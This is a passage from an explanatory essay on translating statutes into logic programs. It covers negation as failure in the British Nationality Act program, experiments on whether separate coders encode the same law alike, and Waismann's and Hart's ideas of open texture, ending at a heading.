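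   if someone found X on D, newborn and abandoned in the UK
   and D is no earlier than commencement
   and not [X was not born in the UK after commencement]
   and not [X was not born to a qualifying parent]
```

The statements in brackets are "the contrary", and the "not" in front of each corresponds to "unless shown". It reads like a faithful translation.

Suppose that in 1984 a nurse finds a newborn girl at the door of a hospital in Leeds, and nobody ever learns who her parents are. The engine's conclusion about her depends on how it interprets the "not" inside the last pair of brackets. If it uses negation as failure there, as it does for the "not" outside, it will treat "X was not born to a qualifying parent" as true whenever it fails to prove that X was. The engine then reasons as follows.

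1. It tries to prove that the girl has a qualifying parent. The file names no parents, so the attempt fails.
2. Because the attempt failed, it accepts that she was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The outer "not" is satisfied only if the engine cannot prove that statement. It has just done so, and the condition fails.
4. The rule doesn't apply, and she is not a citizen under section 1(2).

The program would refuse the very child Parliament wrote the subsection for. The condition about her birthplace goes wrong in the same way, because nobody can prove where she was born either.

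If both negations mean failure to prove, "not not P" holds only if the engine can prove P. The rule would then help only those foundlings who could prove a birth in the UK and a qualifying parent. They would already be citizens under section 1(1), so section 1(2) would have no effect.

Sergot and colleagues concluded that the outer negation must mean failure to prove, while the inner one must be the "not" of classical logic, so someone has to prove that the parents did not qualify. Their version of Prolog offered only the outer kind, so they replaced each negative statement with a positive one that is equivalent in context. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK", and "not born after commencement" became "born before commencement". If nobody has evidence for either, the engine fails to prove them and the baby gets the benefit of the doubt. For the parents, they wrote a rule that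 requires an identified father and an identified mother, neither of whom qualified when the child was born.

The table compares the two versions for a foundling about whose place and date of birth there is no dispute.

| What people know about the parents | Both negations as failure to prove | With the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is known | Refused | Citizen |
| One is known and does not qualify | Refused | Citizen |
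| Both are known and neither qualifies | Refused | Refused |
| One is known and qualifies | Citizen | Citizen |

The workaround still has to establish that an identified parent was *not* a citizen. In principle, one could define the conditions under which a person fails to qualify through any of the Act's routes to citizenship, but the group found that there were too many possibilities. Instead, they had the program ask the user, who could run a separate consultation about the parent. They described this as not entirely satisfactory, though reasonable for most practical purposes.

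The repair also assumes that everyone has a father and a mother, but under section 50(9) an illegitimate child has no father for the purposes of the Act. Suppose the Leeds girl's mother comes forward, and she is an unmarried visitor from abroad. The girl's only legal parent does not qualify, so "the contrary" seems to have been shown. The printed rule gives the intended answer for the case that prompted it, but it still requires an identified father. Without one, the program makes the girl a citizen, which is probably wrong. The paper does not discuss this case, and the full set of rules may have handled it.

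Suppose instead that both parents turn up when the girl is six. They are married, and neither was a citizen or settled when she was born. With these facts added, the program no longer finds that she is a citizen, or that she ever was. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act makes no provision for this and thought that the drafters had not foreseen it. The Act does provide for a similar case in section 1(6), under which a child who became a citizen through an adoption order remains one even if the order is later annulled. A lawyer could argue that a foundling should keep her citizenship too, or that Parliament would have protected foundlings expressly, as it did adopted children, if it had wanted to. Writing the rules revealed this question, but the program gives one answer, and its trace does not show that the point is arguable.

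A smaller discrepancy concerns the date of citizenship. The Act treats the foundling as if she met the conditions of section 1(1), so on the group's assumption she is a citizen from birth. The program makes her a citizen from the day she was found, because her date of birth is unknown. The difference is probably a few days at most, and the group acknowledged that this was an approximation. The discrepancy arose because they encoded section 1(2) as a separate route to citizenship, whereas in the Act it specifies how to apply section 1(1).

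*Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) argued that encoders should keep provisions of this kind as statements about other rules. Its example is a benefit regulation that treats people as blind for six months after they regain their sight. If the encoder simply adds a rule that such a person is blind, the program can conclude that the same person can and cannot see. Routen and Bench-Capon instead leave the rules about blindness alone and add a higher-level statement that the law deems "this person is blind" to be true in certain cases. However, the result can no longer run as a simple logic program, and being able to run the statute directly was much of the attraction of the Imperial approach.

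### Where failure to prove is safe

The abandoned baby was an unusual case. In most of the Act, negation as failure worked well, especially for exceptions. For instance, section 11(1) made certain people British citizens at commencement, subject to exceptions in section 11(2). If nobody can show that an exception covers a person, it is natural to assume that none does.

The assumption is safe as long as the rules include every way a statement could be true. Sergot and colleagues warned that it would fail if people could acquire citizenship by some route outside the Act, and that finding every relevant legal provision is notoriously hard. Kowalski later pointed out that the Act sometimes makes its own list of routes complete. Section 37(4), for example, provides that nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen except under the Act. He proposed that encoders declare when they have given all the rules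 for a term, and that the engine use negation as failure only for those terms. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would not have helped the Leeds baby, because her file was missing a fact about two people, not a rule.

### "But for his death"

The Act often makes a person's rights depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. One provision covers a person who became a citizen by descent "or would have done so but for his having died". Section 7 is one of several harder examples in the full text (Legislationline, *British Nationality Act 1981*, 1981). It depends on whether a person would have been entitled to register if certain paragraphs of the Immigration Act 1971 had remained in force and he had applied. Anyone encoding section 7 therefore has to encode those old paragraphs too.

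Philosophers have long argued about how to evaluate counterfactual conditions, because it isn't obvious which facts to hold fixed. Section 8(2) allows the Secretary of State to register some women whose former husbands would have become citizens at commencement in 1983 "but for" their death. If a husband died in 1975, should we assume he would have stayed in Britain until 1983? He might have emigrated and taken another nationality.

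The group thought that the drafters had not intended any such speculation. They read the phrase as shorthand that saves the drafter from repeating a long set of conditions with one change. They therefore wrote out one set of rules for people who were alive at commencement, and another for people who had died by then but had met all the other requirements before death. For the husband, this means checking his status in 1975 and ignoring what he might have done next. This is very likely what Parliament meant, but it is an interpretation of the Act made by computer scientists.

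They found the work extremely tedious, and it greatly increased the number of rules. They observed that the drafter had used the phrase precisely to avoid all this. Routen and Bench-Capon illustrate the problem with a "holiday benefit" for people who would receive supplementary benefit if they were in the UK. Written out in full, its rule copies the rule for supplementary benefit with one condition removed. A reader checking it against the law has to work out where the copy came from, because the statute contains no such list of conditions. They propose instead a single higher-level condition, that the person's entitlement would be derivable if their presence in the UK were derivable.

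Sergot and colleagues also considered having Prolog temporarily delete the inconvenient fact, run the query and put the fact back. This works, but the rules can no longer be read as logic. They saw finding out what the drafter meant as the main difficulty, and none of these techniques removes it.

### Discretion as an extra condition

A child born abroad can have a right to registration under section 3(2) if somebody applies within twelve months of the birth and a parent meets certain requirements. Section 3(4) adds that "in the special circumstances of any particular case" the Secretary of State may, if he thinks fit, read twelve months as six years. The group expected trouble from this and had little. They wrote two rules, which in simplified form are:

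```
X is entitled to registration under section 3(2)
   if the application came within 12 months of X's birth
   and a parent of X meets the requirements

X is entitled to registration under section 3(2)
   if the application came within 6 years of X's birth
   and a parent of X meets the requirements
   and the Secretary of State has allowed the longer period
```

The last condition is an input condition. This is fine for an official recording a decision the minister has already made. It doesn't help a family with a three-year-old who want to know whether it is worth applying, because the program will ask them for the decision they are trying to predict. The program also doesn't represent "special circumstances" separately from the yes or no, so it can't help anyone judge whether the minister used the power properly. The two rules are a reasonable representation for the purpose of determining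 citizenship, which is all that Sergot and colleagues claimed.

Limits on the minister are harder to encode than permissions. Section 40(5) forbids him to deprive people of citizenship unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski showed that an ordinary if-then rule, with the deprivation as the condition and the minister's being satisfied as the conclusion, does not constrain him. When a user enters that the minister has deprived somebody of citizenship, the program infers that he was properly satisfied, so it would supply a justification for any deprivation, lawful or not.

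Kowalski instead treated the subsection as an integrity constraint, database researchers' term for a statement that must remain true whatever else the system contains. If the minister deprives someone of citizenship without being satisfied as the subsection requires, the result is an inconsistency. Other provisions cannot even be converted into conditions on existing rules. Section 44 relieves the minister of any duty to give reasons for discretionary decisions, and preserves the courts' power to hear cases about rights under the Act. A program that decides who is a citizen has no place for either provision, though both matter to someone who thinks a decision was wrong.

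### Why nobody can prove the axioms

Sergot and colleagues admitted that programmers would regard their trial and error as bad practice, because a program should be derived rigorously from a correct specification. But they thought encoding a statute was closer to writing the specification, so they likened the encoded rules to axioms and a conclusion such as "Peter is a British citizen" to a theorem. The rules can't be proved from anything more basic, so people can only propose them, look at what follows and revise them. Sergot and colleagues called this "quasi-empirical", a term the philosopher Imre Lakatos had applied to mathematics.

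The abandoned baby fits this description well, because the fault shows up as a consequence that the Act was obviously not meant to have. But the method depends on somebody already knowing the right answer. Everyone can see that a foundling with unknown parents should be a citizen. It is much less clear what should happen when her parents turn up six years later, so there is no known answer to compare with the program's.

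Of the four checks set out earlier, logic can deal most fully with the one on the engine, because one can prove that the engine derives only what follows from the rules. Whether the code matches the encoders' reading is harder to check for this kind of program. The rules themselves state that reading, so there is no separate document to compare them with unless the encoders also wrote down what they meant. Writing the reading directly as rules removes a step at which mistakes often happen. But the group's rule for section 1(2), which came from a correct reading and sounds correct in English, would still have failed if the engine had interpreted both negations in its usual way. A lawyer can spot "at most" in place of "less than" by reading the rule, but would have to know how the engine handles "not" to spot this fault.

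The facts that users supply, such as whether William had the right of abode, are not part of the axioms. What remained to be checked was whether the axioms read the law correctly, and the group could test that only case by case.

The group reported that the Act was less imprecise than they had expected, and that where it was imprecise they could usually identify the intended meaning with little difficulty. This is weak evidence that the Act was clear, because no lawyer took part in the encoding and people without legal training may not notice that a phrase has a second meaning. In January 1984 the group demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act. The paper mentions the officials' interest in using such programs for drafting, but does not report that they checked the rules.

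In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Sergot later described systems with a single fixed interpretation of a text as potentially useful for routine administration. For testing proposed laws and advising citizens, they preferred systems that hold several interpretations, including conflicting ones. The citizenship program had only one interpretation. A system with several could have shown the Leeds girl, at six, that her citizenship was arguable, and which reading of the Act she needed a court to accept.

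## Do competent people encode the same law in the same way?

One student, Fariba Sadri, translated most of the British Nationality Act for the citizenship program, so we can't tell from the project whether a second encoder would have written the same rules. If two careful people encode the same statute and their programs give different answers, either one of them has made a mistake or the law is open to both readings. Someone relying on only one program won't know there was a choice. Researchers have since run experiments in which several people encode the same provision separately.

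### One commute, 498 tickets or one

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to encode. Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US Military Academy at West Point tested whether it is, working with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Conti and Hartzog presented the results at a conference on robots and the law, which Robohub covered in *We Robot Conference* (2013). The paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, later became a chapter of the collection *Robot Law*.

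The researchers took speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during a commute of about an hour, and added a second dataset of speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers, working independently, then each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were computer science students, and Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they had two weeks.

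The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of this variation came from the instructions the programmers were given. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) gives figures for two of the groups. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles per hour, and never by more than 10. The group told to implement "the letter of the law" issued 498 tickets, and the group told to implement "the intent of the law" issued one. These are presumably averages or typical results, since the programmers worked alone.

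The following example shows how a driver who rarely speeds could collect 498 tickets. Suppose a car records its speed once a second, and ten readings on a downhill stretch are 57, 57, 57, 57, 55, 57, 57, 57, 57 and 57. Somebody could reasonably write any of these four programs for a limit of 55.

| What the program treats as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 9 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
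| Each stretch above 55, ignoring dips of a second or two | 1 |
| Each reading more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

The first three programs use the same meaning of "above 55" but different definitions of a single offence. How to define a single offence is a legal question that rarely comes up when an officer takes one reading with a speed gun and writes one ticket. The students had to answer it because their data were continuous.

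The fourth program allows some margin over the speed limit, as most police officers do. That is a decision about how strictly to enforce the law, and someone could make it while fully accepting the first program's reading of what the law forbids. Practical Ethics distinguishes the complaint that an algorithm gets something factually wrong from the complaint that it lacks discretion we would like to keep. Some tolerance was reasonable on this drive because hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set to it. A programmer can build in a margin, but has to choose it in advance for every driver. Hartzog similarly told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement, people have to predict the different circumstances before they put the system into use, whereas officers and courts can respond to them afterwards.

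The contrast between 498 tickets and one is between programmers who had been given different instructions, so it doesn't show that programmers with the same instructions disagree that much. The full range, from no tickets to one per reading, has the same weakness if it pools the groups. The choices that "the letter of the law" left open are better evidence, because anyone writing the program would have faced them. The students also had no legal training, so a critic could say that they weren't competent to make these choices.

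Some of the students also received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and a spoken briefing on it. Shay and her co-authors concluded that interpretations could vary widely unless the responsible authority took precautions such as drafting a specification and testing rigorously. A specification could settle whether nine readings count as nine offences. But whoever writes it still has to interpret the law, and if that person is wrong, every programmer who follows the specification faithfully will make the same mistake.

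When the researchers asked the students whether they would want their own programs to monitor their driving, they overwhelmingly said no. They may have thought the programs applied the law badly, though few drivers would want any program to monitor them constantly.

### Three lawyers' versions of the Copyright Act

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, gave a similar task to three research assistants who did have legal training and had already worked together on a larger encoding project. Over two weeks in late 2020, the assistants encoded sections of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that a rule can mark something as obligatory, permitted, prohibited or exempt. Before writing a rule, a coder has to define its terms. Most of these are "atoms", named statements that can be true or false, such as `purposeOf.researchOrStudy`.

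In the first week, the coders encoded four exceptions that allow people to use copyright works without permission for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They could not communicate with each other. In the second week, they encoded three different sections, on what copyright is, when it exists and what infringes it. They first met online for two hours to draft a shared list of atoms, then worked separately as before. They had up to seven and a half hours for coding each week.

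Witt and colleagues measured how similar two coders' work was with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

similarity = items that both coders have ÷ average number of items per coder

If one coder has 40 atoms, another has 60, and 10 are the same, the similarity is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A program compared the atoms and rules as text. The researchers then cleaned the code by hand and repeated the comparison. The cleaning included putting names into one format, removing words such as "the", changing verbs to the present tense and repairing some rules that would not run. The figures below are averages over the three pairs of coders.

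| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The article's introduction describes the increase from 4.27% to 57.64% as growing similarity between the encoded rules, but its results show that these figures are for atoms. The rules as written hardly matched. In the first week the coders wrote between 59 and 70 rules each, and no two coders had a rule in common. In the second week one pair had about one matching rule and the other pairs had none.

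Shared atoms became more common because the coders had just agreed on them. The rise in agreement on rules is harder to interpret because the sections also changed between the two weeks. Witt and colleagues changed them so that the coders would not simply get used to the text, but the sections defining copyright may be easier to encode alike than the exceptions. They acknowledge that the two weeks are not directly comparable and that three coders are too few to generalise from.

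In the first week, cleaning raised the similarity of the atoms from about 4% to about 40%. Most of the changes concerned form and had nothing to do with the law, so the original figure largely measured how people name things.

### When different code is a different reading

The coders' versions differed in several ways, and the similarity score counts them all equally, even differences that don't affect the answer. For example, a coder using Turnip can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Both versions always give the same answer, but a comparison of the text finds no matching rules.

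Coders also differed in how finely they divided the law. For the research or study exception, one coder wrote a single atom covering both purposes, while another wrote eight, separating research from study and, for instance, lecturing from teaching. Witt and colleagues prefer the finer version, partly because an Australian court in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. A program with only the combined atom can still reach the right result, but its trace can't show which purpose the user had in mind, so a reader can't check whether the user applied the right test.

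A few differences look like real disagreements about the law. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders marked these matters as obligations, but the third wrote them as plain statements, which loses the force of "shall". In the rules the article prints for this section, only one coder includes how substantial the copied part of the work is. The other two may have put that in a separate rule.

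Making the code more uniform can introduce new mistakes. Witt and colleagues suggest reconciling the two versions of "research or study" with a linking rule, under which any of the eight narrow atoms implies the one broad atom. However, the narrow atoms are about why somebody *produced* a work, for example for a course of study, while the exception depends on why somebody *uses* it. Going by the atoms' names, the linking rule would let a company that copies a lecturer's notes to sell them claim that its purpose was study, though the atoms' descriptions may rule this out. Witt and colleagues warn that changing a rule's structure to fit a convention can accidentally change its meaning.

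### Comparing answers instead of text

Jason Morris, a lawyer who develops tools for encoding law, criticised the experiment in *ICAIL 2021*, a commentary on Alice Witt's conference talk about it. He welcomed the attempt to see how legal experts use the technology, but he thought similarity between encodings was the wrong thing to measure. He found the rise in shared atoms unremarkable, for the reason given above. He also doubted that the rise in shared rules, from about 16% to 38% after cleaning, meant much, because rules contain atoms. If two people start using the same names, more of their rules will match even if they think about the law as they did before.

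Morris's main objection was that the researchers had not controlled for interpretation. Two coders may write different rules because they understood the section differently, or because they expressed the same understanding differently. A similarity score can't distinguish these causes. Morris proposed choosing one interpretation at the start and telling the coders how the finished rules should behave, but not how to write them. The researchers could then run each encoding on test cases to see whether it behaved as intended. The chosen interpretation wouldn't have to be correct, because the experiment would test how reliably people turn a given reading into code.

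One of the sections from the second week illustrates why behaviour is worth testing. Section 31(1)(c) gives the copyright owner an exclusive right over the commercial rental of certain works reproduced in sound recordings, including literary works "other than a computer program". Two coders handled the exception differently. Simplified, their rules were:

```
Coder 1   the owner has the rental right
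            if copyright exists in the work
            and the work is not a computer program

Coder 2   rule 1: the owner has the rental right
                    if the work is of a kind the section covers
          rule 2: the owner does not have the rental right
                    if the work is a computer program
          rule 2 beats rule 1
```

Witt and colleagues call both approaches technically sound, and they give the same answer for a novel or a computer program that the user has correctly identified. But suppose the file describes something only as a literary work in which copyright exists. In the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established. If "not a computer program" is an ordinary condition, the first version will not find that the owner has the right until somebody confirms that the work isn't a program. The second version will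 find that the owner has it, because nobody has established the exception. The toy benefit system had the same problem with Anna, whose file didn't say whether she was a student. Comparing the text shows only that the two coders wrote different rules, which is also true of the harmless "A or B" example. Running both versions on a file with a missing fact would distinguish this difference from the harmless one.

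The speed-limit experiment did compare behaviour, since every program ran on data from the same drive. But the total number of tickets is a fairly crude measure, because two programs could each issue one ticket for different stretches of road. A better test would compare the programs' answers case by case, and would include borderline cases and cases with missing facts.

Witt and colleagues' own method, "legal alignment", includes such tests. The encoder reads the section in the context of the whole Act, considers Parliament's purpose and, where necessary, applies the courts' conventions for resolving ambiguity. The encoder then writes the rules and runs them on test cases drawn from sources such as court decisions. In this experiment, Witt and colleagues ran only preliminary tests with a few decided cases, so their conclusions rely more on the similarity figures than they should.

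The two sides also disagree about whether anyone but a court can say that an encoding is right. Witt and colleagues decline to call any of the encodings correct, because under the Australian constitution only the courts can settle what a statute means. An encoder also can't ask a court in advance, since Australian courts hear a matter only when there is an actual right, duty or liability to decide. Morris thinks this misunderstands how law works, because governments routinely enforce laws before any court has interpreted them. He argues that courts resolve disagreements, and that where nobody disagrees, the agreed reading is authoritative enough.

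Morris is right that waiting for a judge would make most encoding impossible, but it matters who has agreed on the interpretation. For a benefits program, those people are usually officials and programmers, and a claimant who would have disputed their interpretation may learn of it only when a decision arrives. The lack of disagreement so far is therefore weak evidence that nobody would disagree. Fixing one interpretation in advance, as Morris proposes, would make it much easier to test whether code matches that interpretation, but it would leave out how people arrive at one, which is what we could have learned most about from the copyright experiment.

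Morris also concludes that, because encodings of the same law vary so much, comparing the code with the law is not a useful way to check whether the law was encoded properly. This seems too strong. A bilingual reader can find mistakes in a translation even though a book can be translated well in many ways. Similarly, a lawyer who noticed that one coder had ignored the word "shall" would have found something worth correcting without running any tests. But Morris is right that reading is not enough, as the citizenship program's rule for abandoned babies showed.

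### Does it help to add a lawyer?

People who want to prevent such mistakes usually recommend choosing clearer laws or putting a legal expert on the team. In an influential version of the first idea, the legal scholar Harry Surden argued that computers suit areas of law where officials have so little discretion that outcomes are predictable, such as personal income tax. The speed-limit experiment suggests that choosing clear laws is harder than it sounds, because a law can be clear to the officers who enforce it by hand and still leave a programmer with several choices.

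Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested both ideas. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that contained some definite requirements and some that called for judgement. Each team had to build a tool that would let members of the public describe their circumstances and learn how the law applied to them. Five teams were a single computer scientist, four were two computer scientists, and six were a computer scientist and a law student in the later years of training. The computer scientists were advanced undergraduates or graduate students with web programming experience.

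The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and successive versions of the code. This is an advantage over studies of finished systems, where someone who finds a legal error years later can only guess whether the programmer misunderstood the statute, ignored a colleague's advice or made a typo.

Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular trusted the tools too much.

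Escher and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the two professions reason. Computer scientists learn to work only within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers learn to consider purpose, context and consequences as well. Their example is a clause in an employment contract that forbids someone to work for a competitor. A person who follows only the wording would enforce every such clause, but a lawyer who considers competition and the worker's welfare might release the employee in some circumstances. In the experiment, the two partners approached the statute and the design of the tool differently, and they lacked ways to reconcile their approaches. A law student may know that a phrase has a wider meaning than it appears to, but that knowledge won't affect the program unless the person writing the code understands it too.

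The comparison is too small to show that lawyers don't help. With six mixed teams and nine others, even a moderate benefit could easily go undetected. The mixed teams also had law students rather than bankruptcy lawyers, and a team in a study session has far less time than a company with specialists, a testing department and customers who complain. The finding that having a law student did not solve the problem is more secure, because it rests only on what the mixed teams produced.

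Escher and colleagues argue that many real tools are built under similar conditions, by people with short deadlines and no training in working across the two fields. They cite earlier research which found that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to bid lower, and that lawyers in technology companies hesitate to interfere in design for fear of delaying the engineers. The students' conditions may therefore be closer to practice than one would hope, although it would take a study of professional teams to find out how much better professionals do.

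Perhaps the most worrying result is that the errors tended to make the encodings too strict. If misreadings were independent accidents, we would expect many of them to favour the user. When teams share a tendency to be too strict, several can agree with each other and all be wrong, so a high similarity score, or even identical behaviour on a set of test cases, would be falsely reassuring.

### Disagreement as a way of finding choices

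These experiments mostly concern the first two checks, whether the encoders read the law correctly and whether the code matches that reading. They also show how hard it is to tell afterwards which check failed. Nobody can tell from the rules alone whether the coder who wrote the five matters in section 40(2) as plain statements misread "shall", a failure of the first check, or understood it and didn't bother with Turnip's marker for obligations, a failure of the second.

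A written statement of the intended reading, with examples of what the program should decide, would make the second check possible. Someone else could then run the program on the examples, and a lawyer who can't program could read them and object. This makes Morris's proposal valuable even outside an experiment.

The first check needs people who read the law independently, which conflicts with the usual advice to agree on terms early. The meeting in the second week of the copyright experiment made the encodings easier to combine. But if the three coders had agreed then on one atom for "research or study", they would not have had the disagreement that drew attention to the court's distinction. It may be better to agree on terms after encoding, at least for provisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Two or three people would encode the provision separately, run their programs on the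 same cases, and take the cases with different results to a lawyer. If the programs issued nine tickets, two tickets and one ticket for the same ten seconds of driving, someone would have reason to ask what counts as a single offence before any driver was fined.

This is expensive, and it can't reveal mistakes that all the encoders share, such as the excessive strictness of the bankruptcy tools. Finding those requires evidence from outside the team, such as court rulings, or official records like the company disclosures Bae used in Korea.

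## What can a rule do with a word that has no fixed boundary?

The idea of open texture comes from "Verifiability", a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann that was not about law. Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, which held that a statement is meaningful only if observation could show whether it is true. Its leader, Moritz Schlick, went further and equated a statement's meaning with the method of verifying it. Waismann replied that most statements about the world can never be verified conclusively.

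*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes Waismann's main example. Someone says there is a cat next door, and you go and look, stroke it and hear it purr. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the way people have used the word "cat" so far would not settle whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) divides the reasoning into two steps. We can't finish verifying the statement because our definition of "cat" is incomplete, and the definition is incomplete because no description of a thing covers everything that could turn out to matter.

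*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. If you don't know whether the animal will revive tomorrow, you lack a fact, but if you have watched it revive and still don't know what to call it, no further fact will help. The distinction is useful for law because an official can know everything about a case and still not know whether a word in the statute applies, and checking the facts fed into a program would not remove that doubt.

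Waismann thought that even "gold" was open in this way, since we might one day find a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now disagree, because they think words like "gold" refer to whatever underlying nature science discovers. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but they find Waismann's idea intuitively correct for man-made things such as cars and houses, which are much closer to what statutes regulate. They also quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother", which was clear until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up. The citizenship program treated motherhood as a fact for the user to supply, so with a surrogate birth the user would have had to answer a legal question that looked like a factual one.

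### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that people can communicate only if general words have a core of settled meaning, and that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core. In 1961 he applied Waismann's phrase "open texture" to law.

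Legal scholars still disagree about what Hart meant by open texture. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart was describing something closer to ordinary vagueness than to the kind of doubt raised by Waismann's giant cat. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law must have any open texture beyond that of the language it uses. The disagreement matters to anyone who encodes law because more precise drafting can reduce ordinary vagueness, but if Waismann was right, some doubt will remain however precise the drafting is.

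The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart's account was wrong even about the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked about patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men: a passenger who nodded off at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who brought a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the second man, release the first, and still be faithful to the law, because we understand the law's purpose.

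A program with the rule "X commits an offence if X sleeps in a railway station" would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket, the opposite of what Fuller wanted. The encoder could get Fuller's results by changing the condition to "X settles down for the night in a railway station", but then the rule would no longer match the text of the law, and a lawyer comparing the two would reasonably report a mistake.

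Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without considering its purpose. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) thinks this goes too far, because Fuller's own examples depend on words having meaning apart from a rule's purpose. The truck that patriots want to put in the park as a war memorial is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle. If they had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule against vehicles. Schauer prefers Fuller's example of a rule against sleeping in a station. The passenger who nods off waiting for a train is undoubtedly asleep, so the rule's words clearly cover him, even though applying them would be foolish.

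Schauer seems right, which means Hart and Fuller identified different problems for a rule-based system. The encoder doesn't know whether the wording of Hart's rule covers roller skates, but knows that the wording of Fuller's rule covers the sleeping passenger and has to decide whether to follow it. Legal systems differ in how strictly they hold officials to the wording, so an encoder who follows the text has also taken a position.

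### "Hard to heat"

In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon imagines a benefit, the Heating Addition, payable to a pensioner whose normal residence is "hard to heat". The phrase can be unclear for several reasons, each needing a different remedy.

"Hard to heat" is vague, because houses range from snug to freezing with no obvious point at which they become hard to heat. Waismann thought that people could cure vagueness by giving more accurate rules, as when they agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The phrase is arguably also ambiguous, because "hard" could mean that warming the house costs a lot, or that the rooms stay cold however much the pensioner spends. *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a standard distinction between these two problems. Interpretation can resolve ambiguity by choosing the best of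 several meanings, but when a text is vague, its meaning doesn't settle every case, and people have to decide the rest on other grounds, such as the drafters' goals or practical consequences.

Dealing with both would still leave open texture in Waismann's sense. Suppose the government defines "hard to heat" by the cost of keeping a home at 20 degrees. Some years later, an energy company starts switching off the heating in certain flats every evening to reduce demand. The flats are cheap to heat for most of the day but impossible to heat from five until eight. The definition still gives an answer for these flats, but the people who wrote it had not considered such a case.

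Discretion differs from these because it gives the officer a choice. If the law had granted the addition "where the officer thinks fit", the officer would be deciding whether to grant it, not whether a description fits the house. The citizenship Act gave the minister a similar choice about extending the time limit for registering a child. In practice these categories overlap, because legislators often choose a vague word on purpose and leave adjudicators to work out its limits. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, call a concept open-textured when its conditions are not tightly stated and the courts have to resolve them case by case. Most builders of legal AI systems use the term in this sense, which covers much more than Waismann's unforeseen cases.

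The encoding itself is easy:

```
X is entitled to the Heating Addition
   if X is a pensioner
   and Y is X's normal residence
   and Y is hard to heat
```

Builders have tried several ways of dealing with the last line.

### Leaving the judgement to the reader or the user

The simplest treatment is to assume that the vague term applies and state that assumption as a condition in the answer. Sergot and colleagues gave the example "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". For the heating benefit, the program would print that Peter is entitled if 23 Acacia Avenue is hard to heat. This treatment suited the citizenship Act because its vague phrases occur only beneath a large structure of rules about dates, places and parents, so the program did a lot of useful reasoning before it reached them. The heating law has almost no such structure, so the qualified answer more or less repeats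 the law.

Whoever reads the answer has to make the judgement. An auditor can see that the program did not make it. But the program keeps no record of what the reader decided or why, and if a clerk copies only "Peter is entitled" into a letter, the condition is lost.

Most working systems ask the user instead. The program asks whether 23 Acacia Avenue is hard to heat, the user types "yes", and Peter gets the money. Bench-Capon objects that this skips the real difficulty, because a legally sound answer depends on what adjudicators have decided before. They might have treated any home with an occupant over eighty as hard to heat, which a user relying on common sense would not guess. Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, concludes that asking the user is satisfactory only if the user is a legal expert, which makes the system much less useful.

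A partial remedy is to ask for more detail when the user is unsure. Tyree's *The DataLex Project* describes an Australian system that sometimes has to establish where a contract was made. Most users know, so the program saves time by asking further questions to work it out only if the user answers "don't know". This doesn't help a user who is confident but wrong, since that user never sees the further questions.

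As Bench-Capon and Visser point out, the only source of doubt in a program of this kind is that different users may answer similar questions differently. Two pensioners in identical houses could therefore get opposite decisions, each with a faultless trace. An auditor would find the inconsistency only by comparing the houses, because each trace records only a "yes" or "no" about them. If the program also required a short written reason for each answer, the auditor could compare the reasons, though the rules could not check them.

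### Replacing the word

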